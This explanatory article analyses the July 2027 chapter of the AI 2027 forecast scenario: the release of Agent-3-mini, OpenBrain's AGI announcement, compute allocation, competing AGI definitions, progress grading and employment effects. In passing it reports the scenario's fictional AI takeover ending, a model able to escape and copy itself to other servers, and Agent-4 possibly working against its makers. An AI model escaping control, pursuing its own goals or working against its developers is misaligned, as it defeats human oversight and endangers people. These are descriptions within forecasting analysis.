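# Agent-3-mini and the announcement of AGI in the AI 2027 scenario

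## AI 2027 and the release of Agent-3-mini

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a forecast written as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 onwards as it automates first its programming and then its research. The story has two endings, and in the one its authors thought more likely, AI systems with their own goals end up in control of the world and kill nearly everyone in 2030. In July 2027, before the endings diverge, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at about human level across most intellectual work) and starts selling Agent-3-mini, a cheap relative of a stronger model that it keeps for itself.

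Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. OpenAI hired him a year later. He broke with the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, described how the work was divided in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo produced a first draft in early 2024, and Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research, joined them full time about six months later. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student working part time, forecast computing power and security. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them readable.

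The team wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking after each what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, repeating this several times. About 25 tabletop exercises (in effect, war games) and comments from more than 100 people informed the text.

Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. On large questions, such as timing and the role of government, they tried to write what they thought most likely. The details had to be specific, so any one of them was improbable. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story. The release of a "mini" model in a particular month is another such detail.

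A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been its authors' modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, while their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. It can fall well after the mode when a forecaster assigns a lot of probability to the distant future. Lifland's median for broadly superhuman AI was around 2031. Kokotajlo's was 2027 when the writing began but had moved later by publication. They also thought that the progress depicted during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. If July 2027 passes without anything like the announcement in the story, that alone will not contradict what they believed.

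### The models before it

OpenBrain's first important model is Agent-1, which the company uses internally to speed up its own research. By early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI, meaning that one week of work with AI improves algorithms as much as a week and a half without it. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this ratio, here 1.5, the progress multiplier. It excludes gains from buying more chips, which they credit with about half of AI progress.

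Competitors then match OpenBrain's older public model, Agent-0, and OpenBrain responds by selling Agent-1. Late in 2026, just as others seem to be catching up again, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much and is easier to adapt to particular uses.

The pattern changes in January 2027 with Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress and which OpenBrain does not release. OpenBrain officially cites safety, because tests suggest that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to other servers and survive there if it escaped. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the words "dangers" and "responsibly" in ironic quotation marks and give other motives. OpenBrain wants the model for its own research, further training is still improving it, and releases often lag internal results by a few months anyway. Chinese spies nonetheless steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it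 up, in February.

Agent-3 follows in March. It is a superhuman coder, able to do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies in parallel, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. That implies four copies per coder, but a note to the same passage puts the number at about eight. The progress multiplier rises only to 4, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of research become the bottleneck. Since algorithms account for about half of progress, the overall pace roughly doubles. By June the multiplier has reached 10.

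In April, OpenBrain plans to keep Agent-3 in-house for the foreseeable future, and in May it has no near-term plans to release even Agent-2.

### What happens in July

The other American companies release first, with models that approach OpenBrain's automated coder from January. This puts them about half a year behind, well within the three-to-nine-month gap that AI 2027 assumes throughout. Seeing that they are losing, they press the government for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because OpenBrain already has the President's support.

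OpenBrain responds by announcing AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini. The model is less capable than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper, and "still better than the typical OpenBrain employee". Outside evaluators have had it for a week before the release. It runs on OpenBrain's servers, so customers can use it without having the weights.

AI 2027 introduces the release with the words "In response" but doesn't specify which of the rivals' moves OpenBrain is responding to. Their new products seem a more likely motive than their lobbying, which has already failed. The last OpenBrain release described before Agent-3-mini is Agent-1-mini, although AI 2027 says that it skips minor releases. OpenBrain may therefore have the best model in the world internally but a worse product on the market than competitors half a year behind it. This is also the third time, after Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini, that OpenBrain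 has released a model because competitors were closing in.

Distillation lets OpenBrain compete without releasing Agent-3. In distillation, a developer runs a large model on many tasks, collects its answers, and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. The smaller model is less capable but costs much less to run. OpenBrain has already used a version of this technique to build Agent-3. Copies of the model spend a lot of computation on a hard problem, and training then teaches the model to reach the good answers directly. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a margin note that OpenBrain designed Agent-3-mini to run efficiently so that serving the public would not hold up the company's internal work.

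### The arithmetic of the chips

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on computing power, breaks down how the leading company uses its chips in each quarter. It measures them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2024. In the third quarter of 2027, the company has 12 million H100-equivalents.

| Use | Share in 2024 | Share in 2026 | Share in Q3 2027 | H100-equivalents in Q3 2027 |
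|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 22% | 2.6 million |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% | 2.6 million |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 28% | 3.4 million |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 0.7 million |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 18% | 2.2 million |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 0.4 million |

The customers' share of the chips falls by almost half from 2024, but the total grows so fast that they still get about twice as many as in 2026. More surprisingly, they get three times as many as the AI researchers who, in the scenario, are transforming the field.

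To turn chips into copies of a model, one needs a cost per copy. For the same quarter Dean rounds the research budget up to 800,000 H100-equivalents and has it running 500,000 copies, which makes 1.6 per copy. Suppose OpenBrain offered customers the full Agent-3 at that cost:

- 2.16 million ÷ 1.6 = 1.35 million copies of Agent-3
- 2.16 million ÷ 0.16 = 13.5 million copies of a model that costs a tenth as much

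Serving 13.5 million copies of the full Agent-3 would take 21.6 million H100-equivalents, but OpenBrain has only 12 million in total. If customers wanted only 1.35 million copies, serving them with Agent-3-mini instead of the full model would take about 216,000 H100-equivalents and free more than 1.9 million for other work, well over twice what the AI researchers use.

These numbers are rough, but the factor of ten between the two results holds despite the following uncertainties. The numbers take "10x cheaper" to mean the cost of running a copy, but it might mean the price. They also assume that customers want the same speed as OpenBrain's researchers, about 360 tokens (word fragments) a second. At lower speeds, the same chips would run more copies. Finally, the story has 300,000 faster copies at work in September, while the supplement has 500,000 for the quarter. Using the story's figure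 would lower the two results to about 0.8 million and 8 million.

It is less clear that distillation would deliver a factor of ten. A chip running a language model has to hold the model's weights and a working memory for each conversation in progress. In one of Dean's worked examples, a model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes on a chip forecast for 2027, and the working memory of 440 parallel copies takes up another 11 terabytes. Shrinking the weights to a tenth would free 4.5 terabytes, enough for about 180 more copies, or a gain of about 40%. A tenfold gain would also require a slimmer design throughout, so that each conversation took up less memory. Nothing rules this out, and Dean expects the company's best internal model to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion within 2027 while becoming far more capable.

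The allocation is less reliable than its specific percentages make it look. Dean labels that part of the supplement "Exploratory and uncertain" and calls it a best guess, whereas he considers the sections on chip production and ownership informed forecasts. The allocation also depends on the rapid progress depicted in the scenario. Lifland told AXRP that the team made most of the compute forecast early and carried it over into the story, so the agreement between the two is not independent evidence for either.

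### Would a company release anything at all?

Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, gives a reason to doubt the July chapter in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post that presents its conclusions as his own rather than the team's. He writes that companies "probably won't release many new models" in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, because they would rather spend the resources on going faster. He adds that the public might not even have very good AI products at that point.

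The July chapter partly matches Alexander's expectation. OpenBrain builds two major models between January and July 2027 but sells neither, and Dean likewise expects internal use to delay releases that year. The company releases only one distilled model in those seven months. However, that model is a very good product, far ahead of anything else on the market, which does not match what Alexander expected.

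His argument about resources also weighs against the 18% that goes to customers. Giving those chips to more AI researchers would achieve little, since Dean keeps that group at 6% because research labour is already abundant and chips for experiments are scarce. Giving them to experiments would raise the experiment budget from 3.4 to 5.5 million H100-equivalents, a 64% increase in the resource that limits OpenBrain's progress. Distillation lets each chip provide ten times as much service, but the chips serving customers are still unavailable for experiments.

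Money is a reason to keep releasing models. Dean projects revenue of $140 billion for the leading company in 2027, against $100 billion spent on compute, so the fifth of its chips that serves customers would pay for all the rest. A company that stopped selling would need investors or a government to cover costs on that scale, and one that kept selling an outdated model would lose customers to its rivals. A cheap distilled model therefore looks like a sensible compromise, because it maintains revenue and needs fewer chips while Agent-3 stays internal. Alexander's remark is thus a good guide to what happens to the strongest model, but a poorer guide to whether the public gets anything. OpenBrain would also have had much less reason to release anything in July if its rivals had been a year and a half behind instead of half a year.

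### Is reality keeping pace?

July 2027 is still seven months away, but Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, have checked its earlier predictions against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, concluded that progress on the measures they could quantify was running at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. That figure combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. Growth in computing power was mostly on track, while company valuations lagged. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research also lagged, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large it was to begin with.

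A critic writing on Second Thoughts focused on the research speed-up, which the authors themselves estimated at only 17% of the prediction. The critic argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which have little direct bearing on what AI can do in the real world. The reply was that the AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's projection. That is a fair answer on commercial usefulness, but it doesn't address the speed-up in research, which drives the story in 2027.

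In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75% of the predicted speed, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. The July 2027 chapter is set 27 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 75% of the predicted speed, its events would take 36 months to arrive and occur around April 2028. At 65%, they would occur around September 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but the authors expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay them somewhat further. Their forecasts changed little over this period. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) projected that coding would be fully automated in 2028 if the 65% pace continued. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter.

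In November, the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up work at one of the leading companies. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, on these figures, AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. (Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling, in multiplicative terms, gives 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74.) They wrote that if METR is right, this acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario.

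Progress can be at 75 percent of the predicted speed in the grading and five months ahead of schedule in the November estimate because the two measure different things. The grading averages progress since April 2025 over many indicators and much of the industry. The November estimate covers only the extra speed that one company gets from AI at a single moment. A company can reach a given speedup earlier than OpenBrain does even if the world as a whole has made less progress than the scenario predicted, and the estimate does not imply that anyone now has an Agent-3. The speedup matters more for what comes next, because in the story it causes everything after March 2027. It is also the indicator that looked worst in February.

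Even the most aggressive model from Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher (roughly, an AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers) would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all expect one in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows down. In the scenario, one arrives in August 2027, a month after Agent-3-mini goes on sale.

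That is a large revision to base mainly on one report, and the report has weaknesses. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier research work. Outsiders cannot easily resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

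## What the announcement of AGI means

People in the July 2027 chapter make conflicting claims about AGI. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI. "Tech gurus" announce that AGI and superintelligence are near, which implies that AGI has yet to arrive. Enthusiasts celebrate, while sceptics keep listing things that Agent-3-mini can't do. Kokotajlo and colleagues end the chapter by writing that everyone knows something big is happening "but no one agrees on what it is."

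The announcement is hard to interpret partly because OpenBrain never explains what it means by AGI. The notes in the scenario's PDF edition don't define the term either, in July or in any other chapter through October. The closest thing to a definition is a link to Wikipedia's article on AGI early in the story. AI 2027 uses other, much more tightly defined terms for its own forecasts.

### The thresholds

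The most important of these terms in 2025 was the superhuman coder. Under the definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers. On average, these agents must finish the coding tasks involved in AI research, such as implementing an experiment, 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The definition excludes research taste, which is the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running.

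Agent-3 roughly passes this test. OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run the equivalent of 50,000 of the best coders, each sped up 30 times. With 5% it could run about 41,700, which is 30 times a staff of 1,390. Kokotajlo and colleagues liken OpenBrain's security in early 2026 to that of a tech company with about 3,000 people, so a research engineering staff below 1,390 is plausible. If each coder requires eight copies of Agent-3 instead of four, the maximum staff size falls to about 700, and Agent-3 passes less clearly.

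The team later adopted a weaker threshold, the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as an AI that can do all of a company's coding in place of its entire coding staff, with no thirtyfold requirement. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a higher threshold, the superhuman AI researcher, which must pass the thirtyfold test on the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including research taste.

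The AI Futures Project has two more thresholds, which cover intellectual work beyond coding and AI research. A top-expert-dominating AI matches or beats the top human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work. A superintelligence's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure these leads in doublings, so if the best professional's work were worth four times the median professional's (two doublings), a superintelligence's would be worth sixteen times the best professional's (four doublings).

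| Threshold | What it requires | Agent-3 in July 2027 | Agent-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replaces a company's entire coding staff | Yes | Unclear |
| Superhuman coder | Beats the best engineer at research coding, 30 times faster and in large numbers | Yes, since March | Unclear |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all AI research | No | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | No |
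| Superintelligence | Far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | No |

Agent-3 is not a superhuman AI researcher because it still lacks some human judgement. In June the best researchers at OpenBrain no longer write code, but they still contribute taste and planning, and research would slow by half without the human staff. Agent-3-mini is less capable than Agent-3, so it is not one either.

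It is less clear whether Agent-3-mini is a superhuman coder. AI 2027 uses the term for Agent-3 but never for the mini. Because the mini is ten times cheaper, OpenBrain could easily run as many copies as the definition requires. But the definition also requires the AI to match the company's best engineer, and the chapter compares the mini only with the typical OpenBrain employee.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans would need to get from each of these thresholds to the next without help from AI or more computing power. Their median was about four years from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, with a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be one. They put the next step, to an AI vastly better than any human researcher, at 19 years, and the last, from there to superintelligence, at 95. In the scenario, AI labour shortens the whole sequence to nine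 months, from March to December 2027. OpenBrain announces AGI between two of the milestones, the superhuman coder in March and the superhuman AI researcher in August.

### From a good employee to AGI

OpenBrain offers no argument for its claim, but the chapter suggests one:

1. Agent-3-mini is better than the typical OpenBrain employee.
2. An AI better than the typical employee of a leading AI company is at human level across most intellectual work.
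3. Therefore OpenBrain has achieved AGI.

AI 2027 makes the comparison with the employee in its narration, so it is true within the story. But it is less impressive than it sounds, because Agent-3 has already made the typical employee redundant. By June, most of the humans at OpenBrain can't usefully contribute any more. If OpenBrain measured AGI against its best people, even Agent-3 would fail in July.

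The inference from outperforming an OpenBrain employee to being able to do most intellectual work is weaker. OpenBrain's staff mainly build AI, and OpenBrain has trained its models for that work since Agent-1. Agent-3 is strongest in machine learning. An AI could outperform most machine learning engineers and still be a poor lawyer or manager, so success in this one field is weak evidence that an AI is general.

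The chapter's better evidence is that customers find Agent-3-mini hugely useful in many kinds of remote jobs and developers build many new products on it. This supports a claim about work that people can do through a computer, which fits the chapter's title, "The Cheap Remote Worker", but not about jobs like nursing or plumbing. That limit matters if AGI means the ability to do most paid work, but not if it means human-level intellectual work.

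It is also unclear which model OpenBrain is calling AGI, and the company has little reason to clarify. If it means Agent-3, it has had the system since March and is announcing it four months late. Outsiders can't check that claim, because they can use only Agent-3-mini, and the mini's failures don't refute a claim about Agent-3. If OpenBrain means the mini, anyone can test the claim, but it rests on the weaker system.

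### Before and after the announcement

The people with the most influence over OpenBrain learn little from the announcement. By May, the President and his advisers had seen an early version of Agent-3 and agreed that AGI was "likely imminent", though they disagreed about what would follow. By June, OpenBrain's inner circle had moved on from "Feeling the AGI" to "Feeling the Superintelligence". The White House becomes alarmed in August because of the speed at which AIs are now doing AI research.

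The announcement doesn't settle the question for everyone else either. In October, the tech industry and the intelligence agencies still insist that AGI is inevitable and that America has to be first, which suggests that not everyone accepts that an American company achieved it in July. European leaders also accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" in October, but the leak that prompted the accusation concerned Agent-4, a later and much stronger model.

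Kokotajlo and colleagues may have planned this muddle or may have used "AGI" loosely from chapter to chapter, but it is realistic either way. Changes in what the models can do and who has access to them drive the plot, and the story would be almost the same if OpenBrain had released Agent-3-mini without mentioning AGI.

### Disputes over the coding threshold

AI 2027's own terms have also drawn criticism. The critic at Second Thoughts wished it had said more about which activities make up AI research and development, and therefore about all the abilities an AI would need to speed it up. Without that detail, "superhuman coder" could describe a brilliant programmer who follows detailed instructions, or something close to a complete research engineer.

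*Takeoff Forecast* gives a partial answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research into selecting experiments and implementing them, and assign a superhuman coder only the implementation. They guess that it would make coding about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only about five times faster, close to the fourfold gain that Agent-3 brings in the story.

The boundary is blurry in practice. One of their examples of a superhuman coder's task is to write secure, clean code that captures what the scientist in charge intended. Working out that intention when the scientist has been vague takes considerable research judgement. The automated coder is easier to recognise from outside, since one can ask whether a company still needs people to write code.

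A separate dispute concerns timing. *Timelines Forecast* includes estimates by professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who expected superhuman coders later than the scenario's authors did. FutureSearch's median was 2033, against 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Both sides started from an AI that had mastered RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, and estimated how much more progress it would need to become a superhuman coder. The figures below are medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

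| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take humans a long time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

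Adding up medians gives only a rough total, but the totals differ widely, at about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch expected long tasks to be the easier problem. Its forecasters were more pessimistic about messy real-world work, where nobody supplies a test that shows whether the code is right. Benchmarks measure this kind of work worst, so neither side had much data.

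Lifland and Jurkovic responded mainly by publishing FutureSearch's numbers beside their own. They pointed out that every forecast, including FutureSearch's, gave superhuman coders a substantial chance of arriving by 2027. Lifland then moved towards FutureSearch's view. In May 2025 he lengthened his model's estimates in response to feedback. The team later found a programming error that had made the median about nine months too early. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model with a median of 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old one. The main reason for the later date was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

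In 2026 the forecasts shifted back toward earlier dates. The team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and under its definitions a superhuman coder can't arrive later than that, so FutureSearch's median looks about six years too late to the team. The team has made large revisions in both directions, which is a reason to treat the new date as uncertain.

### Declarations of AGI outside the story

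The first prominent real-world declaration of AGI came less than two weeks after the scenario's publication. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote the same day in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." Cowen dismissed benchmarks and suggested that readers instead ask the model lots of questions, then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.

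This test measures a person's expectations as much as the model, so two people who see identical answers can reach opposite verdicts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed with Cowen, calling his argument "half-assed" in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025). Cowen soon wrote in a follow-up, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), that he didn't mind if people preferred not to call o3 AGI, because it "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics anyway.

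Ethan Mollick, a business school professor quoted by Willison (2025), offered a compromise. He called o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 "Jagged AGI", meaning that they are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often takes an expert to work out where they can be trusted. The term would suit Agent-3-mini well, and it would explain how enthusiasts and sceptics in July 2027 can both be right about what they have seen.

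Cowen also predicted that AGI, however one defines it, would not be "much of a social event per se", because people would take a long time to learn to use it and markets had already priced in rapid progress. The scenario is partly consistent with this. OpenBrain's declaration changes little, but its product sets off an investment rush within the month, much faster than the slow adoption Cowen expected would allow.

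A closer parallel to OpenBrain came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives the definition of AGI being used as systems that are generally smarter than humans, and quotes Brockman as saying "I think we're there." Brockman left it to readers to decide whether they agreed.

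That is a weaker statement than OpenBrain's. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as Brockman's personal opinion and notes that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman referred to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, saying that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said much the same. Because the term no longer had contractual consequences, OpenAI risked little by making the claim.

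The strongest evidence for Brockman was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms a best score of 99.9% on a setup that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves. On the standard setup, where Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, its best score was 62.7%. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard setup. It also found that Astra, with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is far more open-ended.

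Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He may well be right, but that would refute only the claim that Astra matches every human ability, which Brockman's definition doesn't require. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made the more basic objection that no test result can establish that a system is "smarter than humans", because the phrase doesn't specify which humans, at what tasks and with which tools. She concluded that Astra had not been shown to be AGI, though her reasoning also implies that nobody could show that it wasn't.

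Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, sided with Brockman and wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on and is a major partner of OpenAI, so his endorsement adds little support to the claim.

Whether OpenBrain has achieved AGI also depends on which definition in this dispute is used. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Agent-3-mini probably fails that standard, since Kokotajlo and colleagues don't mention an ability to automate most white-collar jobs until the leaked evaluations of Agent-4 in October. The definition "generally smarter than humans" is loose enough that OpenBrain could claim to meet it in July.

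ARC Prize asks whether a system can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The answer depends on whether efficiency is measured in computation or in actions. Even Agent-4 needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn a skill. But on ARC-AGI-3, which counts actions, Astra had already overtaken the median player in September 2026, ten months before OpenBrain's fictional announcement.

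## Jobs and public opinion after the release

In the scenario, Americans start using Agent-3-mini as soon as it is released, but most of them dislike the company that sells it. AI 2027 spreads its figures on jobs and public opinion over four chapters and puts some of the most important ones in margin notes.

| Date in the story | Jobs | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Turmoil for junior software engineers; high earnings for people who can manage teams of AIs | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington |
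| July 2027 | Hiring of new programmers has nearly stopped | 25% approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove, 15% are unsure; 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend |
| August 2027 | No figure | OpenBrain's net approval is falling towards −40% |
| October 2027 | AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024; unemployment has risen 1% in a year | 20% name AI as the country's most important problem |

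The rise in unemployment is presumably one percentage point, for example from 4% to 5%, because a 1% increase in the rate, from 4% to 4.04%, would hardly be worth mentioning.

### The release and the leak

AI 2027 describes a public that already saw AI as a scheme by large technology companies to take people's jobs before Agent-3-mini's release in July. The release doesn't cause a separate backlash. Between July and August, OpenBrain's net approval (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove) slips from −35% towards −40%.

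The "massive backlash" comes in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4 to the New York Times. The memo warns that this stronger model, which the public has never heard of, may be working against its makers. The newspaper also reports that Agent-4 could automate most white-collar jobs. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to the anger, and many legislators call for stopping AI.

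It makes sense that the leak does more damage, because Agent-3-mini worries people but also benefits its customers, while the public gets nothing from Agent-4, which OpenBrain has kept secret. But by October, Agent-3-mini has also been on sale for three months, and AI now does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Some of the 20% who call AI the most important problem may be thinking of their jobs rather than the memo. The story has no September figure that would separate the two concerns.

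### Popular products from an unpopular company

Sixty percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain, and 10%, mostly young people, have an AI for a close friend. That 10% could all be among the 40% who approve of the company or are unsure.

Some people would probably be in both groups, finding Agent-3-mini useful but wishing that nobody had built it. Refusing to use it wouldn't save their jobs, and might put them at greater risk if colleagues kept using it. Other people use AI because their employer has bought it. Sales therefore show that the product is useful to its buyers, but are little evidence of whether the public wants the company to exist.

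Something similar is already happening. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, found that Americans' use and self-reported knowledge of AI had both increased significantly. Nearly half of American workers now use AI on the job, according to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026). Yet Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that more people expected AI to do harm than good in their daily lives.

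### How hiring can stop while unemployment barely moves

Software developers make up only about 1% of American workers. If a tenth of them left the occupation each year and companies stopped replacing them, the occupation would shrink by 10% in a year, and computer science graduates would have great difficulty finding work. But the economy would lose only 0.1% of its jobs. Even if everyone who would have filled those posts stayed unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The actual rise would be smaller, because many of them would take other work or go back to university, and official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for a job.

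The October figures are harder to reconcile. AI 2027 doesn't define a remote job, but if 20% of all jobs in 2024 were remote, AI would be doing 5% of the jobs of 2024, or about eight million. Unemployment has risen by only one percentage point, so roughly six million people would have had to find other work, retire or stop looking.

Unemployment could rise by only one point. American employers ordinarily hire around five million people a month, and companies can give AI the work of people who were leaving anyway. Some of the losses may also have come before the twelve months that the unemployment figure covers. But the one-point rise looks optimistic, because AI had only "started to take jobs" in late 2026. Most of the adjustment therefore has to happen in less than a year, and employers elsewhere have to keep hiring throughout. Kokotajlo and colleagues hedge the figure by noting that AI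 has also created jobs and that economists remain split on its effects.

### The job market in late 2026

The late-2026 chapter is set in the present, so its account of the job market can be compared with real data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers through June 2026, and compares young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI with young workers in less exposed ones.

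They found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The 19% is relative, so if employment in the less exposed group had grown by 10%, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by about 11%.

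Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose, which may also explain the decline. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative decline of 16%. To test this alternative explanation, they controlled for shocks that hit individual firms and checked that the result held without technology firms. They also found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, and that employers had mainly adjusted headcount rather than pay. The 16% and the 19% may not measure exactly the same thing, but in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues confirm that the gap has widened.

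These controls make AI a more likely cause but don't prove that it is one. The think tank Brookings explains that studies of this kind look for correlations between measures of exposure to AI and employment records. Anything else that hurts the same young workers in the same occupations would look like an effect of AI.

The first version of the Stanford study, from August 2025, found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. That is a serious decline, but it is far from the July 2027 chapter's scenario, in which hiring has nearly stopped. About a quarter of this age group turns 26 each year, so if companies had stopped hiring young developers in late 2022, more than half of the group would have been gone by mid-2025. The actual decline was much smaller, so companies were evidently still hiring many of them.

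SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that older workers' employment stayed relatively stable or kept growing in the AI-exposed occupations where young workers' employment declined. This resembles the scenario's late 2026, in which juniors struggle while people who can manage and check the work of AIs are "making a killing". The payroll data support the first claim better than the second, since stable employment does not imply high earnings.

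On balance, the late-2026 chapter is right about which workers would be in trouble, but it is less clearly right about how severe their problems would be or how far AI would be the cause. Total employment shows no sign of a crisis. GPA reports that it has grown by around 6% since late 2022, including in the most exposed occupations.

### The dispute over the public's reaction

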